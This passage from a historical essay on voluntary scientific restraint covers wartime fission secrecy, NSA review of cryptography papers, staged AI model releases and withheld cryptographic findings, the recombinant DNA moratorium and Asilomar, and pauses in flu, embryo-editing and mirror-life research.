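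Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, disputes the importance of the mistake. According to Walker, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, showed in 1941 that impurities in the graphite explained the bad result. Army officials understood this, but judged that purifying enough graphite would cost more than obtaining heavy water from occupied Norway. If Walker is right, the Germans would have learned little from Fermi's number that they did not soon find out for themselves. It could still have saved them some months, and perhaps given them more confidence in graphite when they chose between the two materials.

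Germany would also have needed more than a reactor to make a bomb. It would have had to build large plants to make and extract plutonium, and in 1942 its army decided that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war. The physicists' silence may well have slowed a German reactor, but there is much less reason to think that it prevented a German bomb. Even so, their decision was sensible given what they knew. Withholding the measurement delayed some of their credit, while publishing it could have done enormous harm. They could also still use the result. By 15 May 1940 a letter to the White House had reported the favourable carbon results, and the government later paid for larger experiments.

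The system had two weaknesses that would affect any similar scheme. First, it depended on somebody noticing that a paper was dangerous. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the first step on Turner's route to plutonium. They had not seen the connection with fission, so they had no reason to hold the letter back. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Breit win support. Second, other physicists could work out the underlying idea without much difficulty. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed a similar route to a nuclear explosive in a German report that July, and British physicists were also considering plutonium by the end of the year.

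The other weakness was that a complete stop in publication could alert attentive readers to the subject's importance. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, describes a 1940 paper in the *Physical Review* by two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, on uranium that splits without being struck by a neutron. In 1942 Flerov, by then in the Soviet air force, looked through foreign journals for responses and found that America's best-known nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Spies had already sent Moscow British documents about the bomb, so Flerov's inference did not start that programme by itself.

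After the war, three leading physicists debated by letter when to publish the withheld papers (APS News, 2024). Turner's paper appeared in 1946, the year Congress wrote nuclear weapons secrecy into law.

### Why cryptographers stopped sending their papers

Cryptography is the design and breaking of codes, and until the 1970s governments did most of the advanced work. Academics then invented methods that let people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. This worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1977 one of its employees warned an engineers' society that publishing such work might break arms-export law. A year later the government imposed a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after protests.

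The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried persuasion. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a group of academics and officials, which in 1981 recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask them to change or withhold a paper, but authors and editors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part and the agency seldom objected, but the practice had largely lapsed by the 1990s.

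A dispute in 1989 shows one reason findings in cryptography became harder to withhold. Xerox sent the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on new ciphers. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But an outside reviewer had passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner, who posted it to an internet discussion group. Merkle published the work openly the following year. One person with a network connection could now overrule the agency, the company and the author. That would have been much harder in 1940, when a few editors controlled the only practical way to reach other physicists.

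Cryptographers also disagreed with the NSA about what the harm was. Breit's physicists all feared a German bomb, so authors could understand why their papers were withheld. The NSA might see a strong new cipher as a danger because a foreign army could use it, while its inventor saw it as protection for banks and private citizens. The agency often could not explain an objection without revealing a secret. Biologists had a similar argument in 2011–2012 over whether to publish the details of two influenza experiments.

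Banks and software companies increasingly needed good cryptography, and foreign researchers never had reason to consult an American spy agency. Openness is also useful in cryptography, because people trust a cipher only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. Vermeer concludes more broadly that information is much harder to govern than physical goods, and that controls on it are often necessary but rarely enough.

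### Withholding in AI, from GPT-2 to December 2026

AI developers can withhold the model as well as the research. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing English, and said it would not release the full version for fear of spam and fake news. It published a version about a twelfth of the size, then two larger ones, and finally the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Two young researchers had already built and released their own copy in August. OpenAI delayed public access to such a model by at most nine months, and nobody has shown that the delay prevented any harm.

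Staged release has since become common for models that are good at finding security flaws. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited its Mythos model to about 50 partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. In September, OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but initially reserve its strongest cybersecurity abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Unlike GPT-2's slow release, these programmes let defenders use the withheld abilities to repair their systems before attackers get them.

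The closest parallel to 1940 came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and are not publishing their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

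This decision applied to particular findings and was not a general policy of secrecy. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described new attacks on a digital signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Breit's committee made much the same distinction when it cleared harmless papers for publication.

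As in 1940, the discoverers recognised the danger themselves and had a foreign rival in mind. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. The physicists could not make uranium safe by waiting, but the companies need to keep their secret only until organisations replace their encryption. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and that the United States and Britain aim to complete the change by the start of 2031. However, the new encryption may not protect some messages already sent, since the NSA says adversaries are storing encrypted messages to read later.

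The announcement itself carries a risk that Breit's committee avoided, because it helps rivals decide where to search. Flerov had to infer a secret from missing papers, but anyone can now read that weaknesses exist, that they are mathematical, and which standards do not have them. The companies could hardly have kept quiet, though, because organisations will not pay to replace their encryption quickly without a reason.

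Voluntary withholding covers much less of the field than it did in 1940. Breit could reach nearly every American who might publish on fission through a few journals. The joint statement covers two companies and says that "American labs are not the only research labs". In 1939 only two groups in the world were doing the key experiment, which needed a powerful source of radioactivity. Any developer with a strong enough model can now look for the same weaknesses, and two companies have already found weaknesses independently. How long withholding works therefore depends on how far behind other developers are, and freely downloadable models may be only a few months behind.

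There is also no equivalent of Breit's committee, a group of scientists from several institutions who read each paper and could overrule its author. The companies decided in consultation with the government, and outsiders cannot check whether they withheld too much or too little. The NSA is better placed to judge, but it still has the conflict of interest that troubled cryptographers in 1981, because it also breaks codes.

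Keeping these methods secret is a small sacrifice for the companies, because they can go on selling their models. Stopping the research would be a larger one, and it is unclear whether they have done so. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, and that it is uncertain whether all of them did. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) treats the joint statement as apparent confirmation that tests continue. The statement defends such testing and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But it does not mention a request to pause or say whether either company agreed to one.

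## Pausing research and writing graded rules: recombinant DNA, 1973–1982

Scientists give up more by stopping an experiment than by keeping a result quiet, because they also give up the knowledge. In 1974, molecular biologists agreed to stop some of their experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says it was "universally observed".

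Recombinant DNA is genetic material that biologists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Many bacteria carry plasmids, small rings of DNA separate from their main chromosome. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a plasmid open with an enzyme, insert a piece of DNA from a frog or a fly, and put the ring back into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign DNA along with its own. Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the addition is usually one gene or less, compared with thousands of bacterial genes, so the altered organism is still almost entirely bacterial.

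The worry arose because biologists mostly used *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A researcher who put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli* could easily swallow some by accident, because people still sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth. If the bacteria settled in the gut or passed the plasmid to other bacteria there, the viral genes might spread from person to person and cause cancers years later. A plasmid might also carry genes for a toxin or antibiotic resistance into a bacterium that had lacked them.

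Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned an experiment of roughly this kind in 1971, using SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, tells how Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, heard about the plan and telephoned to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and put off the step that would have placed the viral DNA in *E. coli*.

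### From a conference vote to a moratorium

Berg's decision bound only his own laboratory. In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described how he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids, each making bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. Someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two younger researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the next morning, after about half an hour, the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The meeting's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), drafted a letter asking for a committee to study the problem and recommend "specific actions or guidelines". The participants also voted to publish the letter.

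The Academy asked Berg to form the committee. By then other laboratories were requesting Cohen's plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them planned the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. His restraint alone would not prevent it. Berg and six others met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974, where Norton Zinder said that if they had "any guts at all" they would tell people not to do such experiments.

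Their appeal, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared in July and is known as the Berg letter. It asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. Type 1 would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. Type 2 would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. Biologists could still put ordinary animal genes into bacteria, though the letter advised them not to do so "lightly". It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most American biomedical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international conference early the next year. The signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

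Two late changes made the appeal harder to ignore. Cohen discovered that nobody at the MIT meeting was an expert on plasmids, although the moratorium would heavily restrict plasmid research, and he threatened to publish his own letter. Berg invited him and Boyer to sign, so the inventors of the method joined the call to limit its use. The Academy's president also insisted that the document should not look like a private letter, a problem that had hurt Szilard's plan in 1939, and made the group an official committee.

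Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, promised to abandon type 1 experiments he had already begun. The French research agency imposed similar limits through its grants. Nobody inspected laboratories, so "universally observed" means only that no violation came to light. But a biologist who broke the moratorium would have gained little without publishing, and publishing would have exposed the breach. Biologists were less reliable when violations were easy to hide. From 1972, NIH asked outside researchers who received certain hybrid viruses to sign an agreement on precautions, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them did not keep it.

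### The Asilomar conference

The conference met at Asilomar, in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the scientists himself, about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until it was over. David Baltimore of MIT opened the meeting by telling the scientists that if they could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to.

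The participants did not agree easily. A working group on plasmids proposed an elaborate classification of experiments. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they admitted they had very little experience. Joshua Lederberg feared that the proposals would become legislation. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the proposed restrictions, and Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, thought his own working group was too lax and wrote a minority report alone. He wanted recombinant work with animal viruses to wait until there were safe vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry foreign DNA into a cell). The next day the group issued a stricter text that every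 member had signed.

Sydney Brenner of Cambridge, England, did the most to get the meeting past this quarrel by promoting "biological containment". Researchers would build bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so an escape would do little harm. This would let them resume work without a maximum-security building.

On the third evening several lawyers described the negligence suits that could follow if somebody fell ill. One suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the research. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. In the morning the participants agreed overwhelmingly that "the pause is over" and that work should proceed with safeguards.

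Only four or five people voted against the whole statement in the final vote, among them Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Cohen complained that he could not support wording he had not seen. The vote makes the agreement look firmer than it was. Anderson, one of the meeting's harshest critics, voted in favour because he had not had time to think the issues through.

The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* acknowledges how little anyone knew, describing the first estimates of risk as "difficult and intuitive", and calls for precautions that start high and change with the evidence. It sorts experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk and matches each to a level of containment. Scientists were still to put off experiments with highly dangerous germs and with toxin genes, and to avoid growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could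 make a harmful product.

### How the graded rules worked

NIH's new advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976 and acknowledged in its Federal Register notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, that they were stricter than the conference had recommended. The guidelines banned some experiments and gave each of the others two grades, a P level for the laboratory and an EK level for the bacterium and its plasmid or virus.

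| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Lower air pressure in the whole laboratory, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | An isolated facility where staff work through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that seldom settles in the gut, with plasmids or viruses that rarely spread |
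| EK2 | A weakened version, with laboratory tests showing that no more than one in 100 million would survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals and other surroundings |

*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) gives enough detail to follow one experiment through the scheme. Suppose a biologist wants to copy a chicken gene. The biologist first checks the banned list, which covers dangerous germs, potent toxins, some kinds of drug resistance and any deliberate release of altered organisms, but not chicken genes.

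The quickest method is a "shotgun" experiment, in which the biologist chops up all of the chicken's DNA and puts the fragments into bacteria at random. Some fragments might contain a hidden virus or an unknown harmful gene, so the rules require P3 and EK2. If the biologist first purifies the wanted piece until it makes up 99% of the DNA by weight, and shows that it contains no harmful genes, the work can go ahead at either P2 and EK2 or P3 and EK1. A biologist who starts with a shotgun experiment can move to P2 and EK1 after picking out the bacteria that carry the right gene and showing in detail that they carry no harmful genes.

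A monkey gene would have been much harder to study, because the rules were stricter for animals whose viruses are more likely to infect people. A shotgun experiment with monkey DNA required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. In January 1977 nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, so the experiment could be done only in the country's few P4 laboratories.

The scheme rewarded researchers for reducing the danger. If they used purer DNA and weaker bacteria, they could work in cheaper laboratories. Curtiss's laboratory built one of the first weakened strains approved as EK2. The ranking was partly guesswork, and Fredrickson says one Asilomar working group had assigned containment levels "arbitrarily". But a biologist could look up an experiment's grade before starting, using the DNA's source species and purity, whereas an AI developer has no such table to consult before training a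 model.

### Why biologists complied, and who did not

The moratorium was easy to keep for several reasons. It covered two defined types of experiment, so researchers knew whether they were breaking it, and most of the field could carry on. It lasted only seven months. The signatories had promised to lift it once scientists had made some attempt to evaluate the hazards, a much lower bar than proving the work safe. The leading researchers also knew one another, and many had signed it or attended Asilomar.

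After 1975, funding became more important in enforcing the rules. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes NIH as the field's main funder. A researcher who applied for a grant had to estimate the hazard and name the precautions, the university had to certify its laboratories, and NIH's scientific reviewers checked the researcher's judgement. Scientists had written most of the rules, but by then they were no longer purely self-regulation, because a government agency had made them a condition of its grants.

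Fear of legislation explains the moratorium less well than it explains what followed. The Berg letter came before any serious move in Congress, and the lawyers made their threats seven months after it. Fear probably helped produce the vote at Asilomar, and it gave scientists a strong reason to obey the guidelines in 1977, when Congress was considering several bills.

The best-known breach came the same year, during a race to copy the gene for insulin. A group at the University of California, San Francisco, put the rat insulin gene into a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the resulting bacteria and started again with another plasmid, but they took months to tell their university's safety committee, and NIH learned of it from a journalist. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reports that other scientists had wondered how the group worked so fast, since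 a Harvard team was taking considerably longer on similar experiments. This was another instance of the free-rider problem, because a laboratory that followed the rules could lose a valuable race.

Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* lists two other cases. A Harvard laboratory did recombinant work without the required agreement between the university and NIH. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into patients in Israel and Italy who had an inherited blood disease, and he later lost federal grants. A few cases in several years is a good record for a competitive field. But NIH relied on researchers and universities to report themselves, and the insulin case suggests that they were slow to do so.

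### Cambridge and the companies

While NIH was finishing its guidelines, Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, and a local newspaper put the dispute on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard, held public hearings in the summer of 1976. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that Vellucci changed the subject from research policy to public health, over which American cities have wide powers. Vellucci asked where the waste would go and why such work belonged in a crowded city.

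The city council halted the research, for three months according to Scheffler and six according to Talbot, and appointed a board of residents to study it. The members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony from both sides, they recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra health monitoring. The city's ordinance of February 1977 also banned P4 experiments, and Baltimore complained that the city now forbade work that NIH allowed. Still, the residents, who had no background in the subject, had endorsed most of what the scientists had written.

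The ordinance also covered private companies, which the national rules did not. The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that the first guidelines bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, but Congress passed no law for industry, so in January 1980 NIH invited companies to comply voluntarily. Companies could register their safety committees, and NIH would protect their trade secrets. Talbot counted 51 companies that had done so by 1983. Several also asked permission to exceed the 10-litre limit to make insulin, growth hormone and other drugs. One cannot say what share of the industry this covered without knowing how many companies did not take part.

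Companies reacted to local law in different ways. According to Scheffler, the Californian firm Cetus put its laboratories in a town without rules. When the town passed some, Cetus stayed and hoped nobody would enforce them. Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and found that towns without rules were not necessarily welcoming. In Cambridge, one of its managers wrote, "the battle […] has been fought". The firm helped the city revise its ordinance and accepted inspections and fees in 1981, in exchange for not having to win its permit again every year. Mistakes still happened under this arrangement, and in June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company said the bacteria were not dangerous, but its president still had to take water samples from nearby sewers.

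### Relaxing the rules

By then NIH had loosened its guidelines considerably. The first relevant evidence came in 1975, when Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, published experiments in which K-12 passed through the human gut. They had presented the work at Asilomar as evidence that the strain was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. In June 1977 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease.

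Biologists also discovered in 1977 that stretches of unrelated DNA interrupt many animal genes. Animal cells remove these stretches when they read a gene, but bacteria generally cannot, so a random piece of animal DNA is unlikely to make a working protein in *E. coli*. This made accidents with shotgun experiments less likely, but it did not protect against anyone deliberately preparing an uninterrupted copy.

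NIH took another 18 months to act on the Falmouth consensus. It published a draft, held hearings, and sent a revised version to more than 2,500 people. The new guidelines of December 1978 lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the safest. They also put more outsiders on the national and local committees. The national committee grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about law, public attitudes, the environment or similar matters, and each local committee needed two members with no tie to its institution. After that, anybody could propose a change, and NIH revised the rules about every three months.

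NIH followed a good procedure, announcing each proposal, inviting objections and explaining its decisions. But the people who most wanted looser rules also supplied much of the evidence for loosening them. The historian Susan Wright made this a central complaint in *Molecular Politics*, which treats risk assessment as a political process that "defused" the controversy. She argued that scientists had concentrated on whether *E. coli* K-12 could start an epidemic and given too little attention to other harms, such as illness among laboratory workers.

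### Who should have been at Asilomar

Some critics thought Berg had invited the wrong experts. Anderson called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad" because so few had handled dangerous germs. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the lack of ecologists. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points to the absence of Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons. Inviting more specialists in infection might well have led to looser rules, given what the experts at Falmouth later concluded.

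Some critics objected more fundamentally that scientists had no right to choose the question. During the conference, Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, circulated a letter saying that such decisions "must not be made without public participation". Participants never formally discussed the letter. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who attended, complained later that year that nobody had considered where the research might lead, including the genetic engineering of humans (Inf'OGM, 2025). The historian Charles Weiner wrote that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends" (quoted in GMWatch, 2025).

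Sheldon Krimsky, a scholar who had served on the Cambridge board, criticised Asilomar's choice of participants, unclear decision-making and handling of dissent. He thought the organisers could have asked health and environmental groups for nominations and issued an open call for papers. Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study the relations between science, law and democracy, have more recently objected to using Asilomar as a model. They argue that this lets scientists decide which risks count and leaves the public and the law to respond to the scientists' agenda.

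Berg later replied that the organisers had deliberately left out the ethical questions because they had little time, altering human genes was still speculative, and safety was urgent. Krimsky himself conceded, in Fredrickson's summary, that a more open process might have lost control of the issues. The critics are right that the agenda was narrow, but the members of the Cambridge board also kept to safety and declared the "philosophical issues" outside their task. The board did show, however, that laypeople could handle the technical material, which weakens the case for leaving them out.

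The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting tried the wider approach. In February 2025 they brought about 300 people from six continents to Asilomar, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. The programme covered biological weapons, AI and the release of engineered organisms into the environment. It also had a track on Indigenous biotechnologies, whose members wrote the text recorded by Lee, Chen and Kong (2025) in *A Statement of Shared Stewardship*. Civil society groups still protested, and GMWatch published their protest under a headline that scientists "must not be allowed to self-regulate".

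Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released* reports that the participants spent three months drafting and endorsing 27 separate "entreaties" rather than agreeing on one joint statement. One condemns biological weapons, a subject the 1975 organisers had left out. Another suggests levels of access to the data behind biological AI models, based on laboratory safety levels. Each entreaty needed the support of only 10% of those attending, so publication doesn't show that most of them agreed with it. The broader guest list may have made consensus harder, but so did the larger subject and the lack of a deadline, whereas the 1975 participants had one technique to discuss and a moratorium to end.

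### What if the danger was always small?

On the four tests, the biologists did well at adoption and fairly well at obedience. Nobody has shown that recombinant DNA caused any of the diseases they feared, but this is little help in judging the rules, because the diseases probably wouldn't have appeared without them either. NIH certified the plasmid from the insulin case within months of the breach. The diseases did not appear when NIH lowered its requirements, or in companies it had no power to inspect.

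Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, each a population of bacteria with the same inserted DNA, without a demonstrated hazard. By the rule of three, even one million harmless clones would mean that fewer than about three in a million are dangerous. The evidence is weaker than that, because the clones were not independent trials and few people were looking for slow or subtle effects. It also comes mostly from ordinary genes in a feeble strain of *E. coli*, so we can infer little from it about genes from smallpox or for botulinum toxin. Biologists had agreed not to clone those genes, and that restriction may have prevented serious harm.

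Several of the people involved came to regret the episode. Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine, quotes Watson calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response", and Berg telling a senator in 1977 that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". Fredrickson argued that it is unfair to judge the conference by what people learned later. That is a good defence of the decision, since delaying a few experiments by seven months was a minor loss when nobody could rule out a spreading cancer. But because the danger turned out to be small, the episode is not evidence that self-regulation can control a large one.

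Self-regulation may have worked because the danger was small. Within about two years, experts at Falmouth found that K-12 could not easily become dangerous, and NIH eased the rules just as insulin and other drugs were making the technique valuable. If the experts had found the opposite, biologists would have had to keep the strictest rules for decades, while companies outside NIH's reach could have earned fortunes by ignoring them.

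## Holding a pause when some do not agree: influenza, embryo editing, mirror life and AI

In 1974, almost everyone who could have done the banned experiments accepted the moratorium, which ended after seven months. Biologists have since tried to pause work for much longer, or to pause work that some of their colleagues badly wanted to do. Flu researchers kept to a pause for a year. A Chinese scientist broke the consensus against editing embryos, and several companies now want to end it. Biologists renounced building mirror-image bacteria in 2024, but that promise is untested because nobody can build them yet.

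### Influenza: a pause that held

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed roughly half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. On 20 December the US government asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to print only the main conclusions, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). Its biosecurity board had advised this because it feared that somebody would copy the work.

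A month later the researchers announced a 60-day pause, with 39 signatories from around the world, according to Asian Scientist's *Controversial H5N1 Avian Flu Research Put On Hold For 60 Days* (2012). The board's chair, Paul Keim, had promoted the idea with Fouchier and Kawaoka, and CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* says they modelled it partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium. The signatories agreed not to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They also stopped experiments with the strains that already spread between ferrets, as Nature's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012) explained. All other work on the virus could continue.

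The biologists of 1974 had stopped because they did not know whether their experiments were dangerous, while the flu researchers mostly thought they did know. After almost eight months, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka wrote in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that the pause was originally meant to gain time to explain the benefits of the research and the precautions already in place. They called the experiments essential for preparing for a pandemic. By then both journals had published the disputed papers in full, because the board had changed its mind after seeing revised versions.

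The pause ended in January 2013, a year after it began. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues declared that the pause's aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". They asked anyone working in the United States or with American money to wait for new federal rules, which came the next month. Nobody is known to have broken the pause. Few laboratories had the equipment for the work, their leaders had signed up to the pause, and most of them depended on public grants. The researchers who most wanted to resume decided when the pause would end, though governments still had to approve.

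The US government then imposed a pause of its own. In 2014 staff at federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1 and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The order halted 21 projects, though officials later let ten of them continue. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department set up a review panel for such proposals. In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, a deadline they missed. The US now restrains this work through conditions on public money, which do little to stop a privately funded laboratory.

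### Embryo editing: a consensus that one scientist broke

CRISPR, a method developed in 2012, lets biologists change DNA at a chosen point cheaply and fairly precisely. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the change on. In January 2015 a small group that included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, both organisers of the Asilomar conference, met in Napa, California, and afterwards urged scientists not to attempt such editing in patients for now. That December the organisers of an international summit went further, saying it would be "irresponsible" to proceed until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus". Laboratory research on embryos could continue as long as the embryos were not implanted.

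This statement had no end date and did not specify who would decide when society had reached a consensus. In 2017 a committee of the US national academies wrote that trials might be permissible under strict conditions, which some readers took as a softer position. *The role of scientific self-regulation for the control of genome editing* (2017) presented Napa and Asilomar as examples of self-regulation that can lead to formal regulation.

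In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child followed. Several foreign scientists had known of the plan, and some had told him privately that it was a mistake, but none had warned publicly about it. His colleagues condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The court also found that he had forged ethics documents. That year a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he too wanted to implant edited embryos, but he did not go ahead after Russia's health ministry called it premature.

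Money has since become a bigger threat to the consensus than lone scientists. In 2025 at least three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were working towards embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive alone had raised about $30 million. The companies describe their current work as research and say they would need to show that the method is safe. Three professional and industry bodies in cell and gene therapy responded in May 2025 by calling for a ten-year moratorium. A clause that Congress has attached to spending bills since 2015 is a stronger obstacle in the United States. It stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application for a trial of embryo editing, though a company could still look for a country with looser rules.

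### Why one group is enough

He Jiankui's breach illustrates what the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several groups can act alone, the group most optimistic about the action effectively decides for all of them.

Suppose an experiment is too dangerous to do, and ten groups are able to do it. Each studies the question honestly and has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the work safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one proceeds is about 40%. That chance would be about 14% with three groups and 92% with 50.

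Better judgement reduces the risk, but voting reduces it far more. If each of the ten groups cut its error rate from 5% to 1%, the chance that at least one would wrongly proceed would still be nearly 10%. If they kept the 5% error rate but agreed to act only when at least six of the ten thought the work safe, the chance of a wrong decision would fall to about three in a million, assuming their errors were independent. In practice the risk would be higher, because scientists read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten groups always erred together, the vote would be wrong 5% of the time, as often as a single group.

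Giving every group a veto causes the opposite problem. If the work is safe and each group has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one would veto it 40% of the time. The three philosophers therefore suggested that a group should usually defer to the others' judgement, even when it is confident. But the group most likely to go ahead is also the least inclined to defer.

This problem differs from free riding, which comes from self-interest. A penalty can deter a firm that knows it is cheating, but is less likely to deter someone who believes the work will save lives. He Jiankui seems to have had both motives, since he wanted to be first and publicly defended the experiment as a benefit to families affected by HIV.

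### Mirror life: acting before anyone can do it

Many of life's molecules can take a left-handed or right-handed form, but living things use only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such an organism, so it could spread and harm people, animals and plants on a large scale. They asked researchers not to try to make one and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some signatories had been working towards mirror cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that goal.

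They estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Acting so early makes restraint easier, because nobody has to abandon a product or a nearly finished experiment. It also keeps the number of groups that could act alone close to zero for now. Adoption has been good considering that the danger is entirely hypothetical, which counts against the idea that members must see a prominent hazard before they accept restraint. A UNESCO bioethics committee has since recommended a worldwide moratorium.

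The difficult question is how much of the research leading up to a mirror organism to restrict, and scientists disagreed about it at meetings in 2025. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the signatories did not ask anyone to stop making them. A limit only on making a complete cell could let many laboratories come within a few steps of one, while an earlier limit would require persuading people whose own work is harmless and valuable. No laboratory has announced a mirror bacterium, so it is too early to tell whether researchers will comply.

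### AI: from a pause to a slower pace

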